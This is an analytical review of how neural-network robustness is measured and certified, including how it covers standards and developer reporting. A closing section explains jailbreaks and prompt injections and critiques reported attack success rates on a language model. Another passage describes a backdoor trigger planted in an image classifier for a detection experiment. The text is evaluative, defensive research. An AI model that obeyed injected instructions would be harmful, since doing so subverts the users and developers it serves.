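Random substitution works better when the attacker can only swap synonyms. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with a random member of its synonym set. If the attacker's synonyms have the same sets as the original words, the noisy copies have the same distribution, so the vote over them cannot change, however many words the attacker swaps. If the sets have ten words each and share eight, k swaps can lower the vote share by up to 1 − 0.8ᵏ. A vote share of 95% is then enough to certify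 robustness to two swaps.

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* makes random copies of a graph by flipping pairs of nodes, adding an edge where there is none and removing it where there is one. The flips have to be frequent to hide an attacker's change. With a flip probability of 1%, the change remains in 99% of the copies, so certifying robustness to a single change requires the same prediction on more than 99.5% of them. At 30%, the same prediction on 95% of the copies certifies robustness to four changes, but each copy of Cora, which has 5,429 real edges, would contain about 1.1 million false ones.

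Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann reduced this problem in 2020 by using separate probabilities for removing and adding edges, so that the noise removes edges often but rarely adds them. In the extreme case, the noise only removes edges. If it removes each edge with probability 0.9, a vote share of 95% certifies a prediction against up to six edges added by an attacker, since 0.95 × 0.9⁶ is just above one half. But a node with four neighbours then keeps fewer than one on average, so the vote depends mostly on the node's own features, and the network loses much of the benefit of using a graph.

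## Measures that use the network's internal representations

A Lipschitz bound needs a distance between inputs, and smoothing needs a kind of noise that suits them. Sun and colleagues argue that no single distance between texts works for every task. However, a network turns any input into internal vectors, which have ordinary distances between them. Several measures therefore use these vectors instead of the input. A related approach reduces the input to a summary that provably changes little when the input changes little, then certifies a classifier that uses only the summary.

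### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues split the network at one hidden layer. The layers up to that point turn an input x into a hidden vector z, and the remaining layers turn z into an answer. For two labelled inputs, they divide the difference in loss by the distance between the hidden vectors:

|loss(x, y) − loss(x′, y′)| / d(z, z′).

The *volatility* of the first input is the average of this ratio over all choices of the second. A network has **ε-knowledge continuity** at that layer if its average volatility over the data is below ε. The definition excludes pairs with the same hidden vector to avoid dividing by zero, but this also leaves out the worst kind of confusion, where two inputs with opposite labels have the same hidden vector.

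Suppose a hidden layer places three film reviews at (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4), and the network's losses on them are 0.1, 0.3 and 2.1.

| Pair | Difference in loss | Hidden distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| First and third | 2.0 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Second and third | 1.8 | 4 | 0.45 |

The three reviews have volatilities of 0.30, 0.325 and 0.425, which average 0.35. If the layer placed the third review at (0.66, 0.88), 0.1 from the second, the ratio for that pair would be 18 and the average would rise to 6.67. The measure is therefore high when the network has nearly the same representation for an input it gets right and one it gets wrong.

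The guarantee follows from Markov's inequality. If two inputs are within δ of each other in the hidden space but their losses differ by more than η, their ratio is above η/δ. Since the average ratio is below ε, the share of such pairs among all random pairs is at most

εδ/η.

When the average is 0.35, at most 17.5% of pairs can be within 0.5 of each other and still differ in loss by more than 1.

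The published theorem is stronger, and it can fail. It bounds the share of inputs with unusual loss among only those close to a chosen set. Suppose 0.1% of reviews form a cluster with a loss of 10, while all the others have a loss of 0 and lie at a distance of 10 from the cluster. The average volatility is only about 0.002. For δ = 1 and η = 5, the theorem implies that at most about 0.04% of the reviews within 1 of the cluster differ from the rest of the data by more than 5 in average loss, but all of them do.

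The error comes from squaring a quantity that is negative when δ is small, which makes a useless bound look strong. Sun and colleagues also build a certification algorithm on this theorem. In that algorithm, the quantity is negative at every distance up to the largest in the sample if the sample has four or more inputs. The Markov bound does not have this problem, but it limits only the share of all pairs, not the share of pairs within δ. If one pair in 1,000 is within δ and εδ/η is 1%, all the close pairs could differ in loss by more than η.

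### Results on language and vision models

Sun and colleagues also use volatility as a training penalty. At each step, they pick a hidden layer at random, estimate its volatility from a small batch of examples and add a multiple of that estimate to the loss. They fine-tuned three language models on IMDB film reviews and attacked them with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace words with similar ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

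| Model | Training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 93.6 | 47.9 | 45.2 |
| BERT | on TextFooler examples | 93.3 | 69.2 | 62.5 |
| BERT | volatility penalty | 94.8 | 75.1 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2 | ordinary | 93.6 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-2 | on TextFooler examples | 92.0 | 64.5 | 51.3 |
| GPT-2 | volatility penalty | 94.9 | 87.8 | 90.6 |
| T5 | ordinary | 93.7 | 53.9 | 39.3 |
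| T5 | on TextFooler examples | 96.8 | 77.8 | 60.6 |
| T5 | volatility penalty | 94.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 |

The gains under attack are large, and the penalty did not reduce clean accuracy. But the attacks were limited to 300 queries per review. TextFooler starts by deleting each word in turn to see which ones matter, so on a review of 230 words it would use most of its queries before replacing anything. All the figures under attack may therefore be too high. The comparison also somewhat favours the penalty, because the training on TextFooler examples used only one round of attack and retraining.

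The penalty helped much less on ANLI, a set of questions about whether one text follows from another, which people wrote to mislead language models. Across the three models and three rounds of questions, accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +4.4 points in eight of the nine cases and rose by 11.5 points in the other.

The choice of layer matters too. When the random choice favoured early layers, BERT's accuracy was 87.0% instead of 94.8% on clean text, and 68.2% instead of 75.1% under the TextFooler attack. Sun and colleagues suggest that distances in the early layers mostly reflect a text's wording, which has little to do with its label.

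Sun and colleagues also tested whether volatility predicts which models are easy to attack. Across seven language models, the volatility averaged over all layers explained 35% of the variation in TextFooler's success. Model size and type explained 28%, and all three together explained 48%. They call the correlation between volatility and attack success strong, but with only seven models, chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 16% of the time. Volatility in the later layers predicted attack success best, even though it was low there in most models, so a low value doesn't show that a layer is safe.

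For images, they fine-tuned a ResNet50, a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer on MNIST. They attacked them with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and with a stronger variant, SI-NI-FGSM. They report that the penalty improved or stabilized robustness across attack strengths, but show these results only as graphs and did not test with PGD or AutoAttack.

### Why a hidden distance doesn't certify an input

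The bound εδ/η cannot be used to determine whether a particular typo can change an answer, because it applies to changes of size δ in the hidden space and the typo might move the hidden vector by much more than δ. Ruling this out would require a Lipschitz bound on the layers before the split, under some distance between texts, and the method was meant to avoid needing such a bound. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their certification may not be directly informative without a way to map hidden vectors back to inputs. Many hidden vectors also correspond to no text.

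Similar inputs can have different representations. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) examined how language models internally represent whether a statement is true, and found that this representation depends on the statement's superficial resemblance to the training data. Rewording a statement can therefore disturb its representation even if the meaning stays the same.

Like the probabilistic Lipschitz condition of Mangal and colleagues, the guarantee covers only typical data. The "late step" fit from the section on training has zero loss at both of its training points, so its volatility on them is zero at every layer, even though its answer changes at a distance of only 0.15 from one of them. Sun and colleagues note that their guarantee does not protect against out-of-distribution attacks on large language models.

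The choice of hidden distance can make the measure meaningless. Sun and colleagues prove that knowledge continuity need not reduce accuracy, but their most general proof sets the distance between any two different inputs to 1. The volatility is then the average difference in loss, so any sufficiently accurate network scores well, however fragile it is. They call such distances unreasonable in practice. Ordinary distances have a milder version of the same problem. Multiplying a hidden layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 lowers the volatility tenfold without changing any of the network's answers. Training could therefore reduce the penalty partly by making the hidden vectors longer.

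### Certification through topological summaries

*Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate that does extend to the input. The inputs are point clouds, which are unordered sets of points. A **persistence diagram** summarizes a cloud's shape using discs that grow around every point at the same rate. As the discs overlap, they form loops around empty regions, and these loops later fill in. The diagram lists the radius at which each loop forms and the radius at which it fills in. For four points at the corners of a unit square, neighbouring discs meet at a radius of 0.5 and cover the centre at 0.71, so the diagram contains one pair, (0.5, 0.71).

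The same method can track connected pieces instead of loops, but Agerberg and colleagues use only loops.

Small movements of the points change the diagram only slightly. If no point moves by more than t, the radius at which the discs first cover any given place changes by at most t. Each loop's two radii therefore change by at most t, except that loops lasting no longer than 2t may appear or vanish. The *bottleneck distance* between two diagrams is the largest change in any radius when their loops are paired to make that change as small as possible, with an unpaired loop counting as half its lifetime. Moving the points by up to t therefore changes the diagram by a bottleneck distance of at most t.

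A neural network needs a vector of fixed length, but the number of loops varies. Agerberg and colleagues therefore use the **stable rank**. In the version they report, it lists each loop's lifetime divided by two, from longest to shortest, followed by zeros. Lifetimes of 8, 3 and 1 give (4, 1.5, 0.5, 0, …). If the radii change by at most t, each halved lifetime changes by at most t, and a loop that appears or vanishes has a halved lifetime of at most t. Sorting cannot increase the largest difference between the old and new values, so no entry in the list changes by more than t.

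The classifier on top is a 1-Lipschitz network in the ℓ∞ norm. Each of its neurons computes the largest value of |xᵢ − wᵢ| and adds a constant. If every xᵢ changes by at most t, the neuron's output also changes by at most t. The scores of two classes can each move towards the other by at most t, so half the margin is a safe radius.

The test data, ORBIT5K, consists of 5,000 clouds of 1,000 points each. A simple formula generates the points, and the task is to identify which of five parameter values it used. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the stable rank network with that of Perslay, an ordinary network that takes persistence diagrams as input.

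| Bottleneck radius | Perslay, under attack | Stable rank network, certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| 0.00001 | 27.4 | 79.6 |
| 0.01 | 27.4 | 78.8 |
| 0.1 | 24.8 | 74.6 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 51.3 |

The Perslay figures are upper limits on its robust accuracy and the others are lower limits, so the stable rank network is clearly more robust to changes in the diagram, though its clean accuracy is about 5 points lower. A radius of 1 is large enough to matter, since diagrams from the two most similar classes are 2.7 apart on average, but it is small in terms of the original points. Agerberg and colleagues multiply the diagrams' coordinates by 1,000, so if the coordinates are disc radii, a certificate of 1 covers moving every point by up to a thousandth of the side of the square.

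Perslay collapses at such a tiny radius because the bottleneck distance depends on the largest change, not on how many changes there are. An attack can therefore add many very short-lived loops while keeping the distance small, and an ordinary network may react to all of them. But the attack edits the diagram directly, and there may be no point cloud that produces the edited diagram. Perslay's robustness could therefore exceed 27.4% against an attacker who can only move points. The stable rank certificates cover both kinds of attack.

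The certificates are weak against a single stray point. If the points form a circle of radius 0.2, the loop fills in when the discs reach a radius of about 0.2. Adding one point at the centre lowers this to about 0.1, a change of 100 in the scaled units. The stable rank also discards information. Loops with radii (1, 3) and (11, 13) give the same list, although their diagrams are 1 apart. Majhi, Mitra and colleagues (2026) note in *A Closed-Form Persistence-Landmark Pipeline for Certified Point-Cloud and Graph Classification* that most summaries of persistence diagrams share this weakness, since they guarantee similar vectors for similar diagrams but not different vectors for different diagrams.

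Majhi and colleagues also offer a certificate, which guarantees, with a chosen probability, that their trained classifier gives the same answers as one based on the true average of each class. It does not show that an answer survives a change to the input. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) uses a linear classifier and gives a safe radius for changes to the diagram. The radius is the score's distance from the threshold divided by a Lipschitz constant. That constant grows with the number of points a diagram may contain, so the radius shrinks for complicated shapes.

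### Watching the neurons

Another group of scores uses the outputs of individual neurons. The earliest, *neuron coverage*, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold. Pei and colleagues proposed it to judge how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. However, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found limited correlation between coverage and robustness in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, and Wang, Chen and colleagues cite similar findings in *RobOT*. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that raising coverage led to tests that detected fewer defects and used less natural inputs.

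Pu and colleagues responded with the **neuron cover change rate** (NCCR), which measures how much the neurons' outputs change when random noise is added to the input. Their abstract refers to "specifically chosen neurons", but the definition uses the output of every neuron and no threshold. To compare networks, they take the ℓ2 norm of the change. In the toy network at (1, 2), the perturbation (0.3, −0.4) lowers one hidden neuron and the score of A by 0.1 each, so the norm is 0.14. At (4, 1), the same perturbation gives a norm of 1.57. The larger change correctly indicates that the network is less robust at (4, 1), where the robustness radius is 0.32, compared with 1.58 at (1, 2).

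Pu and colleagues compared three networks each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, one trained ordinarily and two trained with forms of adversarial training. NCCR correctly gave the ordinary network the worst score on both data sets, which accuracy under noise did not do on CIFAR-10. But the two adversarially trained networks differed by only 0.13 points under attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on MNIST, so the comparison shows little more than NCCR's ability to distinguish ordinary from adversarial training.

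The other experiments use NCCR to detect adversarial examples, which tend to react more to noise because they lie close to a decision boundary. A small classifier learns to distinguish clean from adversarial inputs by how each neuron's output changes under noise. Pu and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean input. On ImageNet, a detector trained on three attacks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on five attacks. Its lowest score was on JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels. An earlier detector scored above 0.99 on that attack.

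Pu and colleagues tested their detector on speaker recognition, using recordings of 251 people and two networks that identify the speaker. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 across four attacks, although an existing detector did better on one of them. These tests measure how well the detector identifies attacked inputs, and Pu and colleagues did not compare the robustness of different speaker-recognition networks. They also did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, although they note that such attacks have defeated earlier detectors.

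A further experiment shows how much the result depends on the strength of the noise. Pu and colleagues trained a network with a hidden backdoor, so that a white square in the corner of an image made it give an answer the attacker had chosen. Images with the square had a lower NCCR than clean images under weak noise, but a higher one when the noise was strong enough to destroy the picture.

NCCR does not prove robustness, and it can rank two networks in the wrong order. The "late step" fit is 1 − 20relu(0.9 − x) + 20relu(0.8 − x). Near the training point x = 1, both hidden neurons are inactive, so noise smaller than 0.1 changes nothing and NCCR is zero. The straight-line fit, relu(x) − relu(−x), responds to any noise and scores worse, even though its robustness radius is 1.00 and the late step's is 0.15. Rescaling affects NCCR as well. Multiplying the toy network's hidden neurons by 10 and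 dividing the next weights by 10 raises the change at (1, 2) from 0.14 to 1.0 without altering any answer, but it improves the volatility score.

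## Whether the measures agree, and what standards ask for

Two measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders even if we know every robustness radius exactly. Suppose networks A and B both classify the same four images correctly. A has radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and B has a radius of 0.4 on every image.

| Measure | A | B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
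| Smallest radius | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.3 | 50% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 | 50% | 0% | A |

All four comparisons are correct. B is better against an attacker limited to changes of 0.3, and A is better if the limit is 0.5. A single score for each network gives only one order or a tie, so it cannot reproduce both results.

The measures conflict because the two networks' curves of robust accuracy against radius cross. If one network had higher robust accuracy at every radius, no measure in the table would rank it below the other. In practice, measures also disagree because they estimate different things or estimate them badly. Only tests on real networks can show how often this happens.

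### Lipschitz estimates and attack results

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings such as architecture, training method and amount of data. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They compared a range of measures with the *robust generalization gap*, which is accuracy under attack on training images minus accuracy under attack on test images.

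The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the measure and the gap rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure, computed on the training images | τ with the gap |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 |
| Estimated local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 |
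| Length of the gradient with respect to the input | −0.42 |
| Margin in probability, unaltered images | 0.24 |
| Margin in probability, attacked images | 0.79 |

The negative value for the local Lipschitz constant is surprising, because it means that in about three pairs out of five, the network with the steeper slope had the smaller gap. This doesn't show that steep networks are more robust, since a network that fails under attack on every training and test image has a gap of zero. The 1,344 networks included ordinarily trained ones, which tend to be both steep and fragile. Other networks classified every training image correctly under attack, but none exceeded 65% on test images, so their gaps were large.

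The product of spectral norms had an overall τ of −0.13, but when only one setting changed at a time, its average τ was positive for seven of the eight settings. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. The individual values varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations between 0.40 and 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kim and colleagues conclude that no measure predicts the gap perfectly. A correlation from a study that varied only one or two settings could easily have the opposite sign in another study.

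Zhang and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 networks by a Lipschitz estimate, by CLEVER, by the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack and by two scores of their own. Both new scores use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the predicted class probabilities shift as the input changes. One score, the largest stretch factor of this matrix, gave the same order as the Lipschitz estimate and CLEVER, while the other gave the same order as the attack. The stretch factor, the Lipschitz estimate and CLEVER would be expected to agree, because all three depend on how steeply the output changes near an input.

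They also trained a network on CW adversarial examples. The success rate of the CW attack fell from 93.64% to 29.60%, and the Lipschitz estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but PGD still succeeded on 86.67% of images. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD result aside because the training had used a different attack. However, it is the most informative of the three figures for judging robustness, because it shows that most of the apparent gain disappears when the attacker changes method.

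Comparing only a few networks can make measures seem to agree more than they do. Overstreet, in *Robustness Metrics for Evasion Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested three measures on four MNIST networks and four CIFAR-10 networks. The measures were the length of the gradient, the steepest slope among 100 random neighbours of an image, and a sampled estimate of the Lipschitz constant. In each group, one network had ordinary training and the other three had been retrained on adversarial examples from FGSM, DeepFool or NewtonFool. All three measures correlated strongly with attack success. The Lipschitz estimate usually did best, but the order of the measures reversed for one of the three attacks on MNIST.

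With one fragile network and three more robust ones, a high correlation mostly shows that a measure can pick out the fragile one. It is little evidence of whether the measure can rank the other three. The Lipschitz estimate also used only 45 images, because it was slow to compute.

The choice of images can affect a ranking too. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers using attacks on 1,000 images and CLEVER on 100 of them. Because the study left out the images each network misclassified, each network's average covered a different set, and more accurate networks were tested on more of the difficult images. The study therefore repeated its experiments on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the results were consistent with the main ones.

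Scores based on a network's internal representations also differ in how well they track accuracy under attack. *RDI* (2025) reports that its score, which uses statistics of the network's features, rises and falls with that accuracy. An earlier score, ROBY, which compares distances within and between classes of feature vectors, tracked it poorly in the same tests.

### Noise, corruption and attacks

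Robustness to noise and robustness to attack are mathematically related. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ on every pixel causes an error with probability p, below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least half of the noisy images lie within

−σΦ⁻¹(p)

of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23, although the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is itself about 5.5 long. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% raises the distance only to 0.37. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this relation to argue that methods that improve one kind of robustness should also improve the other.

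The inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance, so a network with a low error rate under noise may be robust, but isn't guaranteed to be. It also limits the distance from noisy images, not from the original image.

The experiments in the same paper mostly support the argument. Training on noisy images and adversarial training both raised average accuracy on corrupted images, even with Gaussian noise left out of the average. But at the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network classified only 55% of images correctly, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. An average over corruptions can hide a failure that is serious for a particular use, such as driving in fog.

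The corruptions come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test images with blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortions at five levels of severity. The paper likewise found that a defence against ℓ∞ attacks made networks more stable under ordinary perturbations. *PRBench* (2025) compares 13 training methods and observes that adversarial training often raises probabilistic robustness as a by-product. However, the adversarially trained network did worse under noise than the other CIFAR-10 network tested by Pu and colleagues.

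Results on ImageNet are less uniform. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 networks with many attacks and several sets of unusual images, and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among networks with the same architecture. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet networks and found that adversarial training improved robustness to attacks and to images from other domains, such as sketches, but they list no such gain for corrupted images.

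Part of the disagreement may come from how each study adjusts for accuracy on unaltered images. Hesse and colleagues divide every robustness score by that accuracy. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 80% of photographs and 32% of sketches, while an adversarially trained one is right on 60% and 27%. The ordinary network is right on more sketches, but the adversarially trained network has the higher ratio, 0.45 against 0.40. The ratio measures how much of its accuracy a network keeps when the images change, but a user usually needs to know how often the network will be right, which the raw accuracy measures.

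More training data can also improve one kind of robustness while reducing the other. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, training on a larger image collection made transformers more robust to corruption but less robust to attack.

Two scores based on attacks should agree more closely. Hesse and colleagues combine a network's accuracy under FGSM and PGD into one score, and report that AutoAttack leads to very similar conclusions. Those conclusions are mostly about the average effects of training methods and architectures, so the two scores could still rank two similar networks differently.

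### The spectral robustness score

*Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) proposes a score based on the frequencies in an image and meant to reflect robustness to both corruption and attack. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies describe fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, but white noise has the same energy at every frequency, so it obscures the fine detail first. A network that relies on low frequencies should therefore be harder to disturb.

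The score takes five steps:

1. Divide the frequencies of the images into eight bands, from lowest to highest.
2. Make a version of each image for every combination of bands, 256 in all, with the other bands set to zero.
3. For each combination, compute the average log-probability of the right class and subtract its value when every band is missing.
4. Give each band its *Shapley value*, a weighted average of how much it adds to every combination of the other bands.
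5. Subtract the lowest of the eight values from all of them, rescale them to add up to 1, and combine them with weights that shrink by a factor of 0.75 from one band to the next.

With two bands, the fourth step is easy to do by hand. If the low band alone has a value of 2.0, the high band alone 0.5 and both together 3.0, the low band adds 2.0 on its own and 2.5 when joined to the high band. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 2.25. The same calculation gives 0.75 for the high band.

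Luo and colleagues computed the score from 200 images for ImageNet networks ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers. They report that it correlates with error on ImageNet-C, under white noise and blur, and under FGSM and PGD attacks. They plot these relationships but give no correlation coefficients. Transformers generally scored higher than convolutional networks, although EfficientNet, a convolutional design, came close.

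These correlations are probably somewhat too favourable. Luo and colleagues chose the factor of 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness, so the correlation may be weaker on new networks. Their attacks also had ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2, three to six times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They measured the damage by the average change in the probability of the right class. An attack strong enough to push that probability almost to zero changes it by roughly its original value, so the result may mainly reflect how confident the network was before the attack.

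Another weakness of the formula is that a preference for high frequencies raises the score, as well as a preference for low ones, because the last step takes the absolute difference from a network that uses all eight bands equally. A network that used only the highest band would score 0.30. One whose reliance on the bands fell steadily from the lowest to the highest would score only 0.17, although by the reasoning behind the score it should be the more robust of the two. The highest possible score is 0.52, not the intended 1, because the scaling mixes two different norms. Most trained networks probably favour low frequencies, so the absolute value may rarely change a ranking, but removing it would be safer.

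Luo and colleagues acknowledge that attacks restricted to low frequencies can also fool networks, a fragility the score would miss entirely. The score is more convincing as a way to explain differences between networks. For example, when the researchers trained three networks on increasingly mislabelled images, the networks came to rely on all frequencies more equally. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) presents the score alongside an analysis of the Lipschitz constant by frequency. The connection is simple in one dimension, where a sine wave of fixed height gets steeper as its frequency rises.

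### Whether one number can be enough

Huang gives the most general argument against measuring robustness with a single number. He defines an input's *escape energy* as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes it fail. The share of typical inputs with an escape energy of at most δ is the share vulnerable to perturbations of size up to δ. Plotting this share against δ gives a curve, and robust accuracy at one radius gives only one point on it.

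The theory also describes how the curve rises. Suppose typical inputs fill a region of dimension m, and the inputs that become vulnerable just above the budget δ spread out from a base of dimension d. If the extra perturbation needed grows like the β-th power of the distance from that base, then raising the budget by a small amount t exposes a further share proportional to

t^((m − d)/β).

If the inputs lie on a surface and the base is a single point, m is 2 and d is 0. The newly vulnerable share then grows like t² when β is 1 and like t when β is 2. Two networks can therefore have the same robust accuracy at δ but differ sharply just above it.

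A second part of the theory separates whether failures exist from whether a particular procedure reaches them. An attack uses information such as the gradient of the loss, which may not point towards the nearest failure. If the attack moves at 60° to the direction that reduces the remaining distance fastest, each unit of movement brings it only half a unit closer. It may need a much larger perturbation than the escape energy, or never reach a failure. Gradient masking is an extreme case of this problem. Accuracy under attack therefore depends both on which failures exist and on how well the attack reaches them.

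This argument is sound, but the theory has limited practical use so far. Huang describes it as structural rather than algorithmic, so it explains what a full description would contain but gives no way to compute one for a trained network. The growth law also holds only where the local geometry is regular, and Huang expects this regularity to be fragile in large models.

The practical reason for using one fixed measure is that researchers need to know which ideas work. *RobustBench* (2020) argues that the field lacked a systematic view of its progress, and aims for the most accurate evaluation that a reasonable computing budget allows. It evaluates more than 120 models with the same attacks, so readers can tell whether a new defence is better than an old one. If researchers could each choose their own measure, they could pick the one that made their network look best, as the designers of A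 and B could.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. RobustBench ranks networks separately for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions, so it sets a standard for each type of robustness and not for robustness as a whole. The 55-network study mainly compares networks over a range of perturbation sizes, which would show that the curves for A and B cross. Hesse and colleagues combine nine qualities, including accuracy, three kinds of robustness and model size, into one score, QUBA, but let users change the weights. The resulting ranking depends on the weights as much as on the networks, so it is useful to someone who can say what they need but misleading as an overall judgment of quality.

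### What official texts require

The international standards on this subject are the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts methods for assessing neural networks into statistical, formal and empirical ones, and lists familiar statistics such as the root mean squared error and the area under the ROC curve. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods. It covers four kinds of property:

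- stability, which means that the answer stays the same throughout a region of inputs
- sensitivity, which concerns how much the output varies within the region
- relevance, which concerns how much each input contributes to the output
- reachability, which concerns the states that a system can get into over several steps.

A proof of stability around an input is a certificate in the sense used here, and a limit on sensitivity is closely related to a local Lipschitz bound. The series names measures and properties but sets no radius or pass mark, so the user has to choose the region and decide how much variation is acceptable.

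In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not specify a norm, a radius or a minimum robust accuracy. Providers can therefore choose how to measure robustness, but Annex IV requires them to disclose their metrics to the authorities in the technical documentation.

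These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the *National Law Review* reported that month.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. In its 2023 request, the Commission asked for accuracy metrics where justified, but for robustness it asked only for specifications that take account of errors, faults and the system's surroundings. A common numerical threshold for robustness would go well beyond that request.

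In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under varied circumstances and recommends that organizations evaluate and document security and resilience. It explicitly does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning discusses adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as defences and describes their drawbacks, but sets no required level for any of them.

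Standards can reasonably avoid setting one threshold for both a spam filter and a medical scanner. But without any rule for choosing a measure, developers can report results selectively. The developer of network A could report robust accuracy at 0.5 and the developer of B at 0.3, and each would appear to have the better product.

### How developers report on language models

Developers of large language models mostly report how often attacks such as *jailbreaks* and *prompt injections* succeed. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks.

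Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports prompt injections by an attacker that adapts its attempts.

| Setting | Attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Operating a computer through its screen, with extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Operating a computer through its screen, with extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

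The number of attempts matters as much here as the radius does for images. A card that gave only the one-attempt figure would make the model look more than four times as resistant to a persistent attacker as it is.

The rates also imply that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and 200 attempts would almost always include a success. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. As with network A, the 17.8% average describes neither the easier nor the harder scenarios well.

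The success rate for a fixed number of attempts leaves out several things that a user would need:

- **The strength of the attacker.** A low rate can come from a robust model or a weak attack, just as with PGD. Two developers who use different attackers cannot compare their figures.
- **The number of scenarios.** The two rates after 200 attempts equal 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests a small test set. If it had 14 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the 57.1% would run from about 29% to 82%.
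- **The size of the change.** The attacker can write whatever it likes, so the figures contain no distance and no radius. They don't show whether an ordinary typing error or rewording would also change the model's behaviour.
- **The cost in usefulness.** A model that refused every request would have a success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of legitimate tasks that the model still completes.

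Even an attack success rate of zero, as in the coding test, does not prove that a model is robust. The certified methods for text cover only a few edits to the input of a small classifier, and an attacker has far more freedom with a language model.
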